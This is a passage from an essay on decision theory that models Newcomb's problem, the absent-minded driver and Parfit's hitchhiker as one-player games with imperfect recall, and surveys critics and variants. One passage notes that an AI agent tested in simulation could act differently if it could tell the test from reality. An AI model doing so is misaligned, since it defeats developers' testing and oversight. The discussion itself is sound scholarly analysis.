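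EU(b) = Σ_z P(z | b) · u(z)

Here z ranges over the leaves, and u(z) is the utility at z. P(z | b) is the product of the probabilities along the path from the root to z. Some of these probabilities come from chance and the others from the strategy.

Bensinger's worry about the action that the agent does not take does not apply here, because the formula never divides by the probability of an action. P(z | b) has a value for every strategy, including those the player will never use, so we can find out what another strategy would lead to by putting different numbers into the same sum. Even if the player is certain to use one particular strategy, the tree does not include this fact, so supposing that she uses another does not contradict the model.

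The five-and-ten problem becomes trivial for the same reason. It becomes a tree with one decision node and two leaves, worth 5 and 10, and the player takes the 10. The spurious proof that led Benson-Tilsen's agent to take the five can't arise here, because it started from the agent's source code, which the tree doesn't contain.

Solving a large game can still be difficult. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) cites a result that deciding whether any strategy can reach a given expected utility is NP-complete for one player with imperfect recall, even in an approximate version. Roughly, this means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Someone who ran out of time would be uncertain about a mathematical fact, which strategy is best. But this would be a limitation of the person solving the game, and the game's description would not have to mention it.

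Slepnev calls his model equivalent to Benja Fallenstein's "simple updateless decision theory" (SUDT). A problem in SUDT consists of possible worlds with probabilities, the situations in which the agent might have to act, and the actions available in each. A function gives the outcome for every combination of a world and a policy, and the agent picks the policy with the highest expected utility. Modelling a 99% accurate predictor requires two worlds, just as it required two world programs in Dai's formulation. In effect, SUDT is Dai's algorithm with a completed table in place of the mathematical intuition subroutine. Slepnev's model is not quite equivalent to SUDT, because a policy in SUDT assigns a single action to each situation, while his player may randomize.

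### The absent-minded driver

Randomizing makes a difference in the first problem to which Slepnev applied his model, which comes from Piccione and Rubinstein's *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997). A man in a bar is planning his drive home. To get there, he has to leave the highway at the second exit, for a payoff of 4. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, for a payoff of 0. If he passes both, he can spend the night at a motel, for a payoff of 1. He knows that he is absent-minded and that when he reaches an exit, he will be unable to tell whether it is the first or the second.

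The tree has two decision nodes on the same path, and both belong to one information set. Piccione and Rubinstein call this form of imperfect recall absentmindedness. Let *p* be the probability that the driver continues at an intersection. He leaves at the first exit with probability 1 − p, leaves at the second with probability p(1 − p), and reaches the motel with probability p². His expected payoff is

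EU(p) = 0 · (1 − p) + 4p(1 − p) + 1 · p² = 4p − 3p²

The slope is 4 − 6p, so the payoff is highest at p = 2/3, where it is 4/3. Always continuing yields only 1, and always exiting yields 0. Even tossing a fair coin at each intersection yields 1.25.

A mixed strategy would not help the driver. He would randomize once, in the bar, between the policies "always continue" and "always exit", and then stick to the result. He would never get home, since that takes one "continue" and one "exit". If he draws "always continue" with probability m, his expected payoff is m, which is at most 1. In a one-player game, a mixed strategy never beats the best deterministic one, because its value is an average of the values of the deterministic strategies it mixes. Behavioural strategies can do better, but only in games with absentmindedness, as J. R. Isbell showed in 1957.

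Scott Garrabrant, later the lead author of the work on logical induction, objected in the comments on Slepnev's post that one should not just assume behavioural strategies. Suppose somebody copies you and puts both copies in identical situations. Each must choose A or B, and you win if they choose differently. You will always lose if identical copies always do the same thing, but you can win half the time if each copy can make its own random draw. Garrabrant thought it an empirical question whether a given agent's copies could draw independently, and did not know whether his own could.

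Slepnev replied that a driver can surely flip a coin at an intersection. Garrabrant accepted this for the driver, since two nodes in an information set only have to be indistinguishable to the player, and the coin may land differently at each. But he thought a deterministic program was a different kind of agent. If Omega simulates such a program and puts a dollar in whichever of two boxes it will not pick, the program cannot win without an outside source of randomness. They agreed to keep behavioural strategies as the default, with the option of disallowing randomness for agents that have no source of it.

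The same question arises for mixed strategies, which need a kind of memory. Tewolde and colleagues describe a footballer who chooses a side before the whistle and again as she kicks, having forgotten her first choice. To play "left both times or right both times, with equal chances", she would have to remember the result of her random draw, so they exclude mixed strategies.

Piccione and Rubinstein were mainly interested in what the driver thinks on the road. Let α be the probability he gives to being at the first intersection. His expected payoff from there is

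α(4p − 3p²) + (1 − α)(p + 4(1 − p))

When 7α is greater than 3, this is highest at p = (7α − 3)/(6α), which equals his planned 2/3 only if α = 1. But if he follows the plan, he reaches the second intersection two-thirds as often as the first, so the natural value of α is 0.6 and the best p is 1/3. He therefore wants to drop the plan, although his preferences haven't changed and he has learned nothing unexpected. If he continued with probability 1/3 at both intersections, he would average 1 instead of 4/3.

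This conflict does not arise in Slepnev's model, because the solution uses no probabilities for the nodes within an information set. The driver works out the plan from the root and carries it out.

### Three trees for Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem the agent gets whatever is in box B under either choice, and gets the extra $1,000 only if she takes both boxes. Her expected payoff is therefore always

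EU = 1,000,000 · P(box B is full) + 1,000 · P(she takes both boxes)

There are at least three ways to draw the tree, which differ in what determines the probability that box B is full. In each, *p* is the probability that the player takes only box B.

In the *fixed-chance tree*, a chance node fills box B with some probability r:

```
chance
├─ box B full (r)
│    player
│    ├─ one box       1,000,000
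│    └─ both boxes    1,001,000
└─ box B empty (1 - r)
     player
     ├─ one box               0
     └─ both boxes        1,000
```

The two decision nodes form one information set because the player cannot see into the box. Under CDT, her expected payoff is 1,000,000r + 1,000(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0 because taking both boxes gains $1,000 whatever r is.

In the *simulation tree*, the predictor makes her prediction by running the agent's decision procedure, and the root is a decision node:

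```
player (in the predictor's simulation)
├─ one box: box B full
│    player
│    ├─ one box       1,000,000
│    └─ both boxes    1,001,000
└─ both boxes: box B empty
     player
     ├─ one box               0
     └─ both boxes        1,000
```

All three decision nodes are in the same information set, because the simulated agent has the same information as the real one. Box B is now full with probability p, so the expected payoff is

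1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p) = 1,000 + 999,000p

This is highest at p = 1, where the player takes one box and gets $1,000,000. The root of this tree corresponds to the first of the two calls to S in the world program.

The player draws afresh at each node, so the simulation and the real agent can give different answers. At p = 1/2, the predictor is right only half the time. With a mixed strategy the two answers would always agree, but the expected payoff would be the same, because it depends on how often box B is full and how often the player takes both boxes, not on how often these happen together. Garrabrant's empirical question therefore makes no difference to Newcomb's problem.

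The information set does matter, because a player who could tell the simulation from reality would take one box in the simulation and both in reality, and collect $1,001,000.

In the *policy-dependent tree*, a chance node fills box B, but its probabilities depend on the player's policy. Suppose the predictor has accuracy q. Box B is then full with probability q if the policy is to one-box and 1 − q if it is to two-box:

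- one-boxing: 1,000,000q
- two-boxing: 1,000,000(1 − q) + 1,000

One-boxing has the higher expected value when 2,000,000q > 1,001,000, or q > 0.5005, where q is the predictor's accuracy. The predictor therefore only has to be slightly better than chance. At 51% accuracy, the expected value is $510,000 for one-boxing and $491,000 for two-boxing.

AlephNeil introduced nodes of this kind as a third type, alongside the player's nodes and nature's. He compared them to telepathic robots that can look into the player's mind before she acts. Such nodes go beyond the textbook definition of a game. Piccione and Rubinstein make the probabilities at each chance node part of the description of the problem, and Tewolde and colleagues also require a fixed distribution at each one. The simulation tree does meet the textbook definition, but it has absentmindedness, which is a form of imperfect recall, and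 Piccione and Rubinstein note that game theorists traditionally set aside games with imperfect recall.

AlephNeil argued that a telepathic node is equivalent, for the purposes of decision theory, to a player's node in the same information set. The equivalence holds for a predictor with accuracy q. If we add to the simulation tree an ordinary chance node that reverses the prediction with probability 1 − q, one-boxing and two-boxing each have the same payoff as in the policy-dependent tree, and every chance node has fixed probabilities.

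It does not work for every predictor. Nozick's original predictor, for example, also leaves box B empty for coin-flippers. If we take this to cover any randomizing, an agent who one-boxes with probability p gets $1,000,000 at p = 1 and an expected $1,000(1 − p) for every smaller p. This payoff approaches zero as p approaches 1, then jumps to $1,000,000. In a textbook game, as Tewolde and colleagues point out, expected utility is a polynomial in the probabilities of the strategy, and polynomials are continuous. No finite number of simulations can therefore reproduce this predictor exactly. A predictor who ran n simulations and filled the box only if all of them one-boxed would come close for large n, with a payoff of 1,000,000pⁿ + 1,000(1 − p). In both cases the best policy is still to one-box for certain.

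### Does the choice of tree already contain the answer?

A causal decision theorist can accept all this arithmetic and still say that the fixed-chance tree is the right one. The game then seems to settle nothing, because whoever draws the tree has already decided whether the contents of the box depend on the player. In a comment on Slepnev's post, lackofcheese made the general point that such diagrams have uncontroversial solutions but don't answer the underlying question without a theory of which diagram to draw.

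The smoking lesion problem has the same structure as Newcomb's problem, with the lesion in place of the prediction. AlephNeil granted that at first sight the two trees should look alike, except that the lesion's link between the node and the player's act would be probabilistic. He nevertheless drew the lesion as an ordinary chance node, so the player smokes. He argued that the lesion could only influence the choice by partly writing the player's source code in advance, and a UDT agent chooses as if nobody had written any of it yet. One commenter liked the post but said that this step "seems like cheating". The example shows at least that a correlation in the story is not enough to determine the tree. One also has to judge whether the correlation runs through the player's policy, and CDT and UDT differ over how to treat a correlation that does.

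A good reply to the causal theorist is that the fixed-chance tree leaves out part of the story. In that tree the predictor is right about a one-boxer with probability r and about a two-boxer with probability 1 − r. These probabilities add up to 1, so the predictor cannot be 99% accurate about both. The tree is wrong if the story means that she would predict this player correctly under either policy.

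The causal theorist can answer that the 99% is a record over many people. Most who took one box found the opaque box full, and most who took both found it empty. For any one player, r is already settled, and is high if she looked like a one-boxer and low if she didn't.

This answer puts the root of the tree after the prediction. If the root comes before the prediction and the player chooses her policy there, the policy is one of the causes of the prediction, and a causal theorist can use the policy-dependent tree as well. The causal theorist will agree that one-boxing is the ex ante optimum, the best policy to adopt in advance, but will deny that this makes it rational to leave $1,000 behind later. To conclude that the act of one-boxing is rational, one needs the further premise that the player should carry out the policy that was best from the root.

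One argument for this premise comes from the absent-minded driver. Piccione and Rubinstein describe a minimal principle of rationality, according to which someone who has chosen an optimal strategy need not check it again when she acts, unless her information or preferences have changed. In Newcomb's problem with a closed box, neither has changed in any relevant way, so a player who accepts the principle should one-box if that was her plan. The causal theorist must reject the principle or add an exception, for instance that a plan also needs checking when something it could have influenced is now in the past. Parfit's hitchhiker learns that he has been rescued, so the principle doesn't cover him. Piccione and Rubinstein thought their principle conflicted with another plausible one, that one should maximize expected payoff at every moment given one's beliefs, and they called the conflict a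 paradox.

AlephNeil defended his trees with more ambitious premises, including that there is no objective present moment and that a person does not differ in principle from an automaton that functions identically. Anyone who accepts these premises has a reason to count the simulation as another point at which the player chooses. Few causal theorists will accept them just to solve Newcomb's problem. But in some cases the simulation tree is the natural description even without them. Tewolde and colleagues give the example of developers who test an AI agent in simulation before they let it act in the real world. If the agent cannot tell whether it is in the simulation or the real world, a game with imperfect recall describes its situation, whatever one thinks about the present moment.

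### Is the problem underspecified?

In *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* (2010), Wolpert and Benford argue that the story does not determine which game the agent is playing, so the question is "not properly posed". The paper later appeared in the journal Synthese as *The lesson of Newcomb's paradox* (2013). Benford had often discussed the problem with its inventor, William Newcomb, who said he would just take box B.

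They work with two variables, the agent's choice y and the prediction g. There are two ways to break up the joint probability of these:

P(y, g) = P(g | y) · P(y)

P(y, g) = P(y | g) · P(g)

A reasoner called Fearful uses the first line, where the predictor controls her accuracy, P(g | y), and the agent controls P(y). The agent should then one-box, as in the policy-dependent tree. A reasoner called Realist uses the second line, where the predictor controls P(g) and the agent controls P(y | g), which must be the same for both values of g because the agent cannot see the prediction. The agent should then two-box, as in the fixed-chance tree.

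Wolpert and Benford prove that the agent cannot be playing both games. Suppose the predictor is right with probability α, greater than 1/2, whichever choice the agent makes, and the agent one-boxes with probability z, strictly between 0 and 1. When the prediction is "one box", the odds that the agent one-boxes are αz to (1 − α)(1 − z). When it is "both boxes", they are (1 − α)z to α(1 − z). If the choice is independent of the prediction, these odds must be equal, so α/(1 − α) = (1 − α)/α. This holds only if α = 1/2, which contradicts the assumption that α is greater than 1/2. Wolpert and Benford conclude that somebody must specify which game the agent is playing, and that the question then has a unique correct answer. They add that the predictor's accuracy is a distraction, since the conflict arises at almost any accuracy. A later paper that builds on theirs, *Newcomb's problem isn't a choice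 dilemma*, agrees that the original story lacks causal information.

The proof is sound, but it shows less than Wolpert and Benford claim. The predictor's accuracy doesn't affect whether the two games conflict, though it does affect the best choice within Fearful's game, where the agent should take both boxes if the accuracy is below 0.5005. The proof also doesn't apply to an agent who is certain to take one box or certain to take both. Such an agent's choice never varies, so it is independent of the prediction even if the predictor is accurate. Wolpert and Benford note this, and add in a footnote that such an agent does better to take one box.

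Wolpert and Benford go beyond conventional game theory because, they say, Fearful's agent would have to move first in a conventional game and the predictor would have to observe the move, although the story puts the prediction first. The simulation tree also meets this objection, since the prediction comes first in it. The real choice is independent of the prediction once the policy is given, as Realist wants, and the predictor is always right about a deterministic policy, as Fearful wants. Both hold because the tree has a third variable, the policy, which affects both the prediction and the choice. FDT's graph for Newcomb's problem has the same structure. Wolpert and Benford are right that y and g alone leave the question open, but it does not follow that there are only two games to choose from.

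### Judging by results

If the story alone does not determine the tree, one might compare how well different agents do. One-boxers usually leave much richer than two-boxers, which seems to favour the trees in which one-boxing is best. Yudkowsky and Soares often argue for FDT in this way.

Schwarz objects in *On Functional Decision Theory* that the result depends on how one measures success. One-boxers have the higher average overall. But among people who faced a full box, two-boxers got $1,001,000 and one-boxers $1,000,000, and among people who faced an empty box, two-boxers got $1,000 and one-boxers nothing. The overall comparison and the comparisons within each group are both correct. They favor different choices because one-boxers face full boxes far more often, and the question is whether a one-boxer's choice deserves credit for that. Comparing overall averages already evaluates policies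 from the root, so the averages are not independent evidence for evaluating them that way.

Schwarz grants that the overall average matters to an engineer who wants to build an agent that does well over its lifetime. But he says the engineer might do better to build an agent that follows CDT and cares about other people. This agent would still two-box, but Newcomb's problem hardly ever comes up. He also points out that somebody might reward followers of CDT and punish followers of FDT. The commenter artifax replied that no decision theory can protect an agent from being punished for its theory. The one-player game makes this reply precise. In the game, two players with the same strategy have the same expected utility whatever theory led them to it, so the model can't represent someone who punishes agents for their theories rather than their policies.

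Yudkowsky and Soares try to exclude such cases by restricting the comparison to "fair" problems, in which the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves, or would behave, in the dilemma. Schwarz replies that causal theorists will not count Newcomb's problem as fair, because the outcome also depends on the contents of the box, which the agent does not control. This is the same disagreement as the one about the trees, since the contents are an independent fact in the fixed-chance tree but depend on how the agent would behave in the other two.

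artifax made a further point, which is that the situations in which a follower of CDT comes out ahead are either impossible or rare. If the predictor is perfect, no two-boxer ever faces a full box. If she is merely very good, few do. Schwarz answered that he had fallible predictors in mind, and he accepted that purely selfish followers of FDT often do better on average. He thought it a somewhat better test to compare theories across a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how the agents came to face them, but admitted that he could not prove this.

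A more direct challenge came from dxu, a LessWrong user whose comment a reader relayed to Schwarz. Schwarz assumes that the person deliberating is real. dxu objected that nothing in the description of such a problem guarantees this, since the person might be a hypothetical version whose behaviour determines what happens to the real one. Schwarz replied that he was sure he was real and that nothing he could do would make him merely hypothetical. How good this reply is depends on how the predictor works. If the predictor relies on statistics or on the agent's face, no one else is deliberating, and Schwarz's certainty is reasonable. But if the predictor runs a simulation that receives the same information as the agent, the simulated agent will be just as sure that it is real, and it will be wrong. In that case even a follower of CDT may have a reason to take one box.

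## Parfit's hitchhiker as a one-player game

Unlike the agent in Newcomb's problem with a closed box, Parfit's hitchhiker sees something relevant, the city, before he chooses. A tree for his problem must therefore put this observation before the choice, and the best choice may depend on whether we evaluate it from before or after the observation.

### The tree and its numbers

Let V be the value of being rescued, c the payment and q the driver's accuracy. Dying in the desert has value 0. The simplest tree has a chance node whose probabilities depend on the hitchhiker's policy:

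```
driver reads the hitchhiker
├─ predicts payment (q if his policy is to pay,
│                    1 - q if it is to refuse)
│    hitchhiker in the city
│    ├─ pay           V - c
│    └─ refuse        V
└─ predicts refusal
     desert           0
```

The two deterministic policies have these expected values:

- paying: q(V − c)
- refusing: (1 − q)V

Paying is better when q(V − c) > (1 − q)V, or

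q > V / (2V − c)

With V = 1,000,000 and c = 1,000, paying beats refusing if the driver's accuracy is above about 0.50025. At 99%, paying is worth $989,010 and refusing $10,000. The threshold is a little lower than the 0.5005 in Newcomb's problem, because a one-boxer gives up $1,000 even when box B is empty, while the hitchhiker pays only if the driver rescues him. A higher price raises the threshold. If the driver wanted $800 for a rescue worth $1,000, she would have to be right more than 83% of the time for paying to be better.

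Game theorists often solve a tree by backward induction, which starts with the last decision and works towards the root. The hitchhiker makes the last decision in the city, where refusing yields V and paying yields V − c, so the hitchhiker refuses. The driver probably foresees this, so the whole game is worth (1 − q)V, or $10,000. The ex ante optimum is to pay, which is worth $979,010 more.

The two methods usually agree. If every chance node has fixed probabilities and the player never forgets anything, a better choice at one node cannot lower the expected value at the root. In this game it can, because when the hitchhiker switches from paying to refusing, he gains $1,000 in the city but becomes much less likely to get there. Backward induction leaves out this loss because it compares the options at a node assuming that play has already reached it.

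The transparent version of Newcomb's problem, where the prediction is about what the agent does on seeing two full boxes, has the same structure. If box B turns out to be empty, the agent may as well take the $1,000 in box A. The policies that remain differ in what the agent does on seeing the million:

- leaving box A: 1,000,000q + 1,000(1 − q) = 1,000 + 999,000q
- taking both: 1,001,000(1 − q) + 1,000q = 1,000 + 1,000,000(1 − q)

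Each policy is worth $1,000 more than the matching policy for the hitchhiker, so the threshold is again 0.50025. In *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, a survey of decision problems in which advanced AI systems might fail, Casper (2020) counts both problems as failures of CDT and EDT. He judges theories by which one a utility maximizer would want to precommit to using, and acknowledges that people disagree about what it means for a decision theory to behave optimally. A causal theorist who rejects his standard can accept the arithmetic and still take both boxes.

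The calculation also depends on which observation the prediction is about. Suppose that a perfect predictor instead asks what the agent would do on seeing box B empty, and fills box B if the agent would then leave box A. The best policy is to leave box A when box B is empty and take both boxes when it is full. The predictor fills box B, and the agent collects $1,001,000. The hitchhiker can't use this kind of trick, because the driver wants to know what the hitchhiker would do in the city, where he would have to pay.

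### Commitment and resolve

Parfit's hitchhiker is a clear case of a dynamic choice problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice*, a person has such a problem when her choices each seem to serve her concerns well but together serve them badly.

The usual remedy in game theory is commitment, which means changing the later payoffs in advance. Suppose the hitchhiker could deposit $1,001 with a third party who returns it only if he pays the driver. In the city, refusing would then save him $1,000 and cost him $1,001, so backward induction would lead him to pay. He should accept any fee below $979,010 for this arrangement if the fee is due whether or not the driver stops. Philosophers call someone who predicts what he will want later and plans around it a sophisticated chooser.

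Edward McClennen defended an alternative called resolute choice, in which the agent adopts a plan and later carries it out because it was the plan. A resolute hitchhiker needs no deposit. *McClennen on Resolute Choice* says that the agent must be able to defend such a plan both when he makes it and when he acts on it. The defence is that coordinating his choices over time saves resources he values at both times, in this case the fee. In the city, the resolute hitchhiker has V − c, which is more than he would have if he had also paid a fee, and much more than if he had made no credible promise. But he can also see that refusing to pay would now leave him with V, so the defence works only if he compares whole plans rather than the options still open to him.

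A UDT agent makes the same comparison without needing to plan in advance. If it found itself in the city without having considered the problem before, it would work out which policy was best from the root and follow it, whereas a resolute agent would have no plan to keep.

### When the driver runs a simulation

Suppose that the driver makes her prediction by simulating the hitchhiker. She shows the simulated hitchhiker the city, and stops for the real one if the simulated one pays. The tree then begins with a decision node, and all its branches belong to the player:

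```
player (shown the city in the driver's simulation)
├─ pay: the driver stops
│    player (in the real city)
│    ├─ pay           V - c
│    └─ refuse        V
└─ refuse: desert     0
```

The two decision nodes form one information set because the player sees the same thing at both. If he pays with probability *p* at each node, the driver rescues him with probability *p* and he then pays with probability *p*. His expected payoff is

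EU(p) = p(V − pc)

The slope is V − 2pc. If the price is at most half the value of the rescue, as it is with the standard numbers, the payoff keeps rising until p = 1, so the best policy is to pay for certain. At higher prices, the best probability of paying is V/(2c). For V = 1,000 and c = 800, this is 0.625, and the expected payoff is 0.625 × (1,000 − 500) = 312.5.

Always paying yields 200 and always refusing yields 0. A mixed strategy averages the two, so it cannot yield more than 200. The behavioural strategy does better because about 23% of the time the simulated hitchhiker pays and the real one keeps his money.

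The assumption of independent random draws therefore matters here, unlike in Newcomb's problem, because the payoff depends on how often the hitchhiker is rescued and refuses to pay. In this example, the assumption raises the value of the game by more than half.

The modeller has to decide whether the draws are independent, because the story leaves this open. Dai had to make the same decision in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, where his world program gives each call to S its own string of random bits. He says to remove the strings if only pure strategies are allowed. In a similar program for the hitchhiker, separate strings make the expected payoff of 312.5 possible. If the driver's simulation and the real hitchhiker receive the same string, their answers always match and the expected payoff is p(V − c), which is at most 200.

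The driver could also protect herself by running more simulations. If she runs n independent simulations and stops only if every simulated hitchhiker pays, the expected payoff is pⁿ(V − pc). In the example, the best p rises to 0.83 with two simulations and 0.94 with three. With four or more, the player should always pay. Randomizing is therefore a good policy only against a driver who runs very few simulations. Such a driver also fits the original story poorly, because when she runs one simulation of a player who pays with probability 0.625, more than a third of the people she rescues keep their money.

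The simulation also weakens the inference from "I see the city" to "I am safe", because the simulated hitchhiker sees the city too. Suppose the hitchhiker reasons causally, thinks he is equally likely to be the simulated or the real one, expects the other to pay, and cares only about what happens to the real one. Paying gains V − c if he is the simulated hitchhiker, since the real one will be rescued and will then pay, and costs c if he is the real one. Paying is therefore better when V > 2c, and paying for certain is then also optimal ex ante. The standard price meets this condition, so even a follower of CDT would pay such a driver.

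Causal reasoning about one's location does not always lead to the best policy. Vivek Hebbar, a contributor to LessWrong, gives a counterexample in *Operationalizing FDT* (2026). Somebody simulates a deterministic agent three times in identical circumstances, and each copy may press a green button at a cost of $1. If at least two copies press it, the agent gets $1,000. The policy of pressing earns $997. But causal reasoning gives a copy no reason to press if it expects neither of the others to press, since pressing alone would only lose $1, or if it expects both to press, since the agent would get the $1,000 anyway. The hitchhiker avoids this problem because a single simulated payment is enough to bring about the rescue.

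### A driver who is never wrong

If the driver is infallible, a hitchhiker who would refuse to pay never reaches the city. Leong pointed out in *Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors* (2018) that this makes it hard even to ask whether refusing would be rational. The question supposes that a hitchhiker who never pays is in the city, which contradicts the driver's infallibility. Since anything follows from a contradiction, one could prove both that he would refuse there and that he would pay. The driver has the same difficulty, because she has to predict what he would do in the city.

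One might avoid the contradiction by giving the driver a tiny error rate. Suppose she draws a number from 1 to 10,000, stops for anyone if it is 1, and otherwise predicts perfectly. Even if she draws 120, we can consistently imagine that she drew 1 and that the refuser reached the city. Leong objects that an agent may want to treat perfect and imperfect predictors differently. For example, a hitchhiker might pay only drivers he knew to be infallible. He would refuse in the imagined case, so an infallible driver who predicted by this method would leave him in the desert, although he would have paid her.

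The driver might instead check whether it is logically coherent for this hitchhiker to be in the city. Leong found it unclear what this would mean in practice. If a hitchhiker commits to refusing in an impossible situation, it is hard to say what that commitment covers, because all contradictory situations are logically equivalent.

Leong's solution separates a situation from the input that represents it. For the hitchhiker, he uses three descriptions of the world: waiting in the desert, being in the city, and remaining in the desert after the driver has gone. Each leaves out how the hitchhiker makes decisions, and each has a corresponding sequence of observations. A fixed procedure turns the sequence into a number, say 2 for the city, and the decision algorithm takes that number and returns an action. The algorithm "never pay" returns "don't pay" for the input 2. There is no contradiction,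 because an algorithm can take a number as input even if the number represents a situation the algorithm could never be in. The driver then has to predict the output for the input 2.

After rereading Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT), Leong added that it already does something very similar. A policy in UDT has an entry for every input, including observations that the agent could not make without contradiction. Leong also explains in *Perfect Predictor* that a perfect predictor of a computer program could be one that has the program's source code and knows what input the program will receive. A hardware fault or a hacker could still make the prediction wrong, but "perfect" is a good enough abstraction.

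The one-player game includes this repair from the start. A policy assigns an action to the information set "in the city" whether or not play gets there. With q = 1, the formula gives V − c for paying and 0 for refusing, without dividing by the probability of being in the city. In the simulation tree, the refuser does see the city, because the driver shows it to the simulated version of him, but he cannot see it in reality. If he knows that the driver simulates him perfectly and is certain that he will refuse, he should conclude from seeing the city that he is in the simulation.

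When the driver reads faces, nobody gives the hitchhiker an input. The repair then requires that his face reveal how he would respond to seeing the city, even if he never sees it. This seems reasonable, since people have many dispositions that are never tested, but it is still an assumption about the hitchhiker, and the modeller makes it by writing down a policy for him.

### Forgetting the rescue

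In the tree, one evaluates a policy from a point before the hitchhiker has observed anything. Hebbar instead starts with an agent that already knows it is in the city, and asks how FDT's intervention on the agent's decision function could lead it to pay. In Hebbar's graph, arrows run from the node "Does my algorithm pay?" to the rescue, which is worth 1,000, and to the payment, which costs 1.

When a CDT agent intervenes on its act, it makes no difference whether it also forgets the facts downstream of the act, because it has not observed them yet. In Hebbar's graph it does make a difference, because the rescue is downstream of the agent's algorithm and the agent has already observed it. If the agent keeps this knowledge, it expects 999 from paying and 1,000 from refusing, so it refuses. If it first forgets everything downstream, it expects 999 from paying and 0 from refusing, so it pays.

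Hebbar treats this forgetting and the usual cutting of incoming arrows as separate choices, which gives four possible rules:

| | Keep downstream facts | Forget downstream facts |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the incoming arrows | refuses | pays |
| Leave the incoming arrows | refuses (this is EDT) | pays |

Two of the rules pay in Parfit's hitchhiker, so that problem gives no reason to prefer one to the other. They differ in a problem called logical XOR blackmail, in which an agent finds a proof that it will either die soon or set fire to $10, but not both. Burning the money does nothing to prevent its death. If the agent forgets but leaves the incoming arrows, it burns the money because doing so is good news about its survival. It keeps the money if it also cuts the arrows. Hebbar thinks it is unclear which rule is better.

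With either of these rules, the hitchhiker can pay without being updateless about logic. He can keep learning and using mathematical facts, since the forgetting step removes whatever depends on his choice. This supports Leong's side of the 2019 exchange, at least for this problem. However, Hebbar thinks the agent still needs updatelessness about logic for a version of counterfactual mugging in which a logical fact replaces the coin. The approach also has requirements that the game does not.

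One of them is a way to forget a fact without forgetting how it relates to other facts. The hitchhiker must set aside "I am in the city" and still remember that the driver takes people there if they would pay. This is easy for a location, but harder for a mathematical fact whose consequences the agent has already worked out. Hebbar suggests returning the agent's beliefs to an earlier state, but has no specific method. The problem doesn't arise in the tree, because the calculation starts before the observation and the agent has nothing to forget.

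The approach also needs the graph, which Hebbar builds by guessing which logical facts cause which and then checking whether the agent's probabilities fit the guess. The graph implies, for instance, that some facts should become irrelevant to each other once the agent knows a third. If the agent already knows too much for this test, it can check whether the shortest arguments for two facts share parts. Hebbar says a proper formalization would do without the initial guess. For now, somebody has to decide that the rescue depends on the hitchhiker's algorithm, just as whoever draws the tree has to decide that the driver's simulation is one of the player's decision nodes.

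In Hebbar's full procedure, the agent also never updates its beliefs about the world on observations. The reason comes from the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which researchers wake a woman once if a coin falls heads and twice if it falls tails, and she cannot remember an earlier waking. On one view, she should consider tails twice as likely as heads when she wakes, because tails leads to twice as many wakings. If she also reasons that her decision to bet on tails settles what she does at both wakings, she counts the second waking again and accepts odds of 4 to 1. If she does not update, she counts it only once. But this rule alone would lead the hitchhiker to pay, since he would never treat the rescue as settled. In the full procedure, forgetting therefore seems to matter only for facts that the agent has established by reasoning.

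Hebbar adopts the forgetting rule because the agent would refuse to pay without it, so the rule is not an independent argument for paying. Hebbar accepts that a reader may reject the analysis and hold that one should pay only because of a commitment.

### The complaint that paying is irrational

The complaint is that the hitchhiker is now safe whether or not he pays, so paying costs him $1,000 and gains him nothing. Schwarz takes the same view of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes.

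Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, replies to this kind of complaint with an example adapted from David Hume. A farmer's crops will be ready next week, and his neighbour's a week later. Each would do better if they harvested both fields together. The neighbour will help first if she expects help in return. Once she has helped, though, the farmer will have nothing to gain from helping her, because he is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida, and he is indifferent to her. He is also a poor liar, and she is a good judge of sincerity. If he thinks he will have sufficient reason not to help her, he cannot sincerely assure her that he will help, so they harvest alone.

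Gauthier imagines an objector who wants to avoid this loss and still maintain that returning the help would be irrational. The objector first suggests that the farmer has a reason to return the help but a better reason not to. This fails because the farmer would know which reason was better, so his assurance would still be insincere. The objector then suggests that the reasons change in strength, with the plan mattering most when the farmer gives his assurance and the burden of returning the help mattering most when he has to act. But the farmer can foresee this change, so his assurance would again be insincere.

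The objector's last suggestion is that the farmer should make himself believe, falsely, that returning the help is rational. Parfit took largely the same view of his hitchhiker, and Gauthier notes that the objector might be Parfit. Gauthier grants that the position is consistent, but thinks it relies on a mistaken analogy between action and belief. The standard for a belief is truth, which does not depend on how we form beliefs, so a useful belief may still be false. Gauthier sees no reason to think that individual acts have a similar standard of their own. He evaluates a way of deliberating by its whole effect on the agent's life, including the acts it makes possible, such as giving a sincere assurance. An act is rational if it has adequate support from a rational way of deliberating. Returning the help is then rational even though the farmer knows he will lose something by it.

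The policy-based reply to the complaint has the same form, since evaluating a policy of paying means counting the rescue as well as the cost. Neither argument refutes someone who thinks that an agent in the city should consider only what each remaining option would lead to. Comparing outcomes doesn't settle the matter either, for the same reason as in Newcomb's problem. Payers do far better on average, but every refuser who reaches the city is $1,000 richer than every payer there.

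The strength of the complaint depends on how the driver makes her prediction. If she simulates the hitchhiker, he may be wrong to think himself safe, because he may be the simulation. If she is infallible, a hitchhiker who would refuse to pay never reaches the city, so he can't benefit from refusing. The complaint is most persuasive when the driver is fallible and reads the hitchhiker's face, because the hitchhiker then knows that he is real and that he would keep the money if he refused.

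Gauthier would have you honour an assurance if, and only if, you expect when the time comes that honouring it will leave you better off than if you had never given it. If you promise to meet somebody tomorrow come what may, and have forgotten that you need the time to prepare for an important interview, you may break the promise. But if you offer $100 for something that is worth that much to you, you should pay the $100 even if its owner would have sold it for $50. The hitchhiker passes this test at any price below V, since without the assurance he would have died. In counterfactual mugging, an agent that had promised to pay if it lost the coin toss would, after losing, be worse off paying than if it had never promised. Gauthier's test therefore allows it to keep its $100, whereas the ex ante optimal policy requires it to pay.

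## What the game takes as given: which parts of the world are the agent

The modeller decides which nodes in a tree for Newcomb's problem or Parfit's hitchhiker belong to the player. If the predictor runs a simulation, the modeller writes "player" at the root because the story specifies whom the predictor is simulating. The calculation does not check whether this label is correct. An agent that had to draw the tree itself, from an unlabelled description of the world, would first have to locate itself in that description.

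### Simple and general UDT

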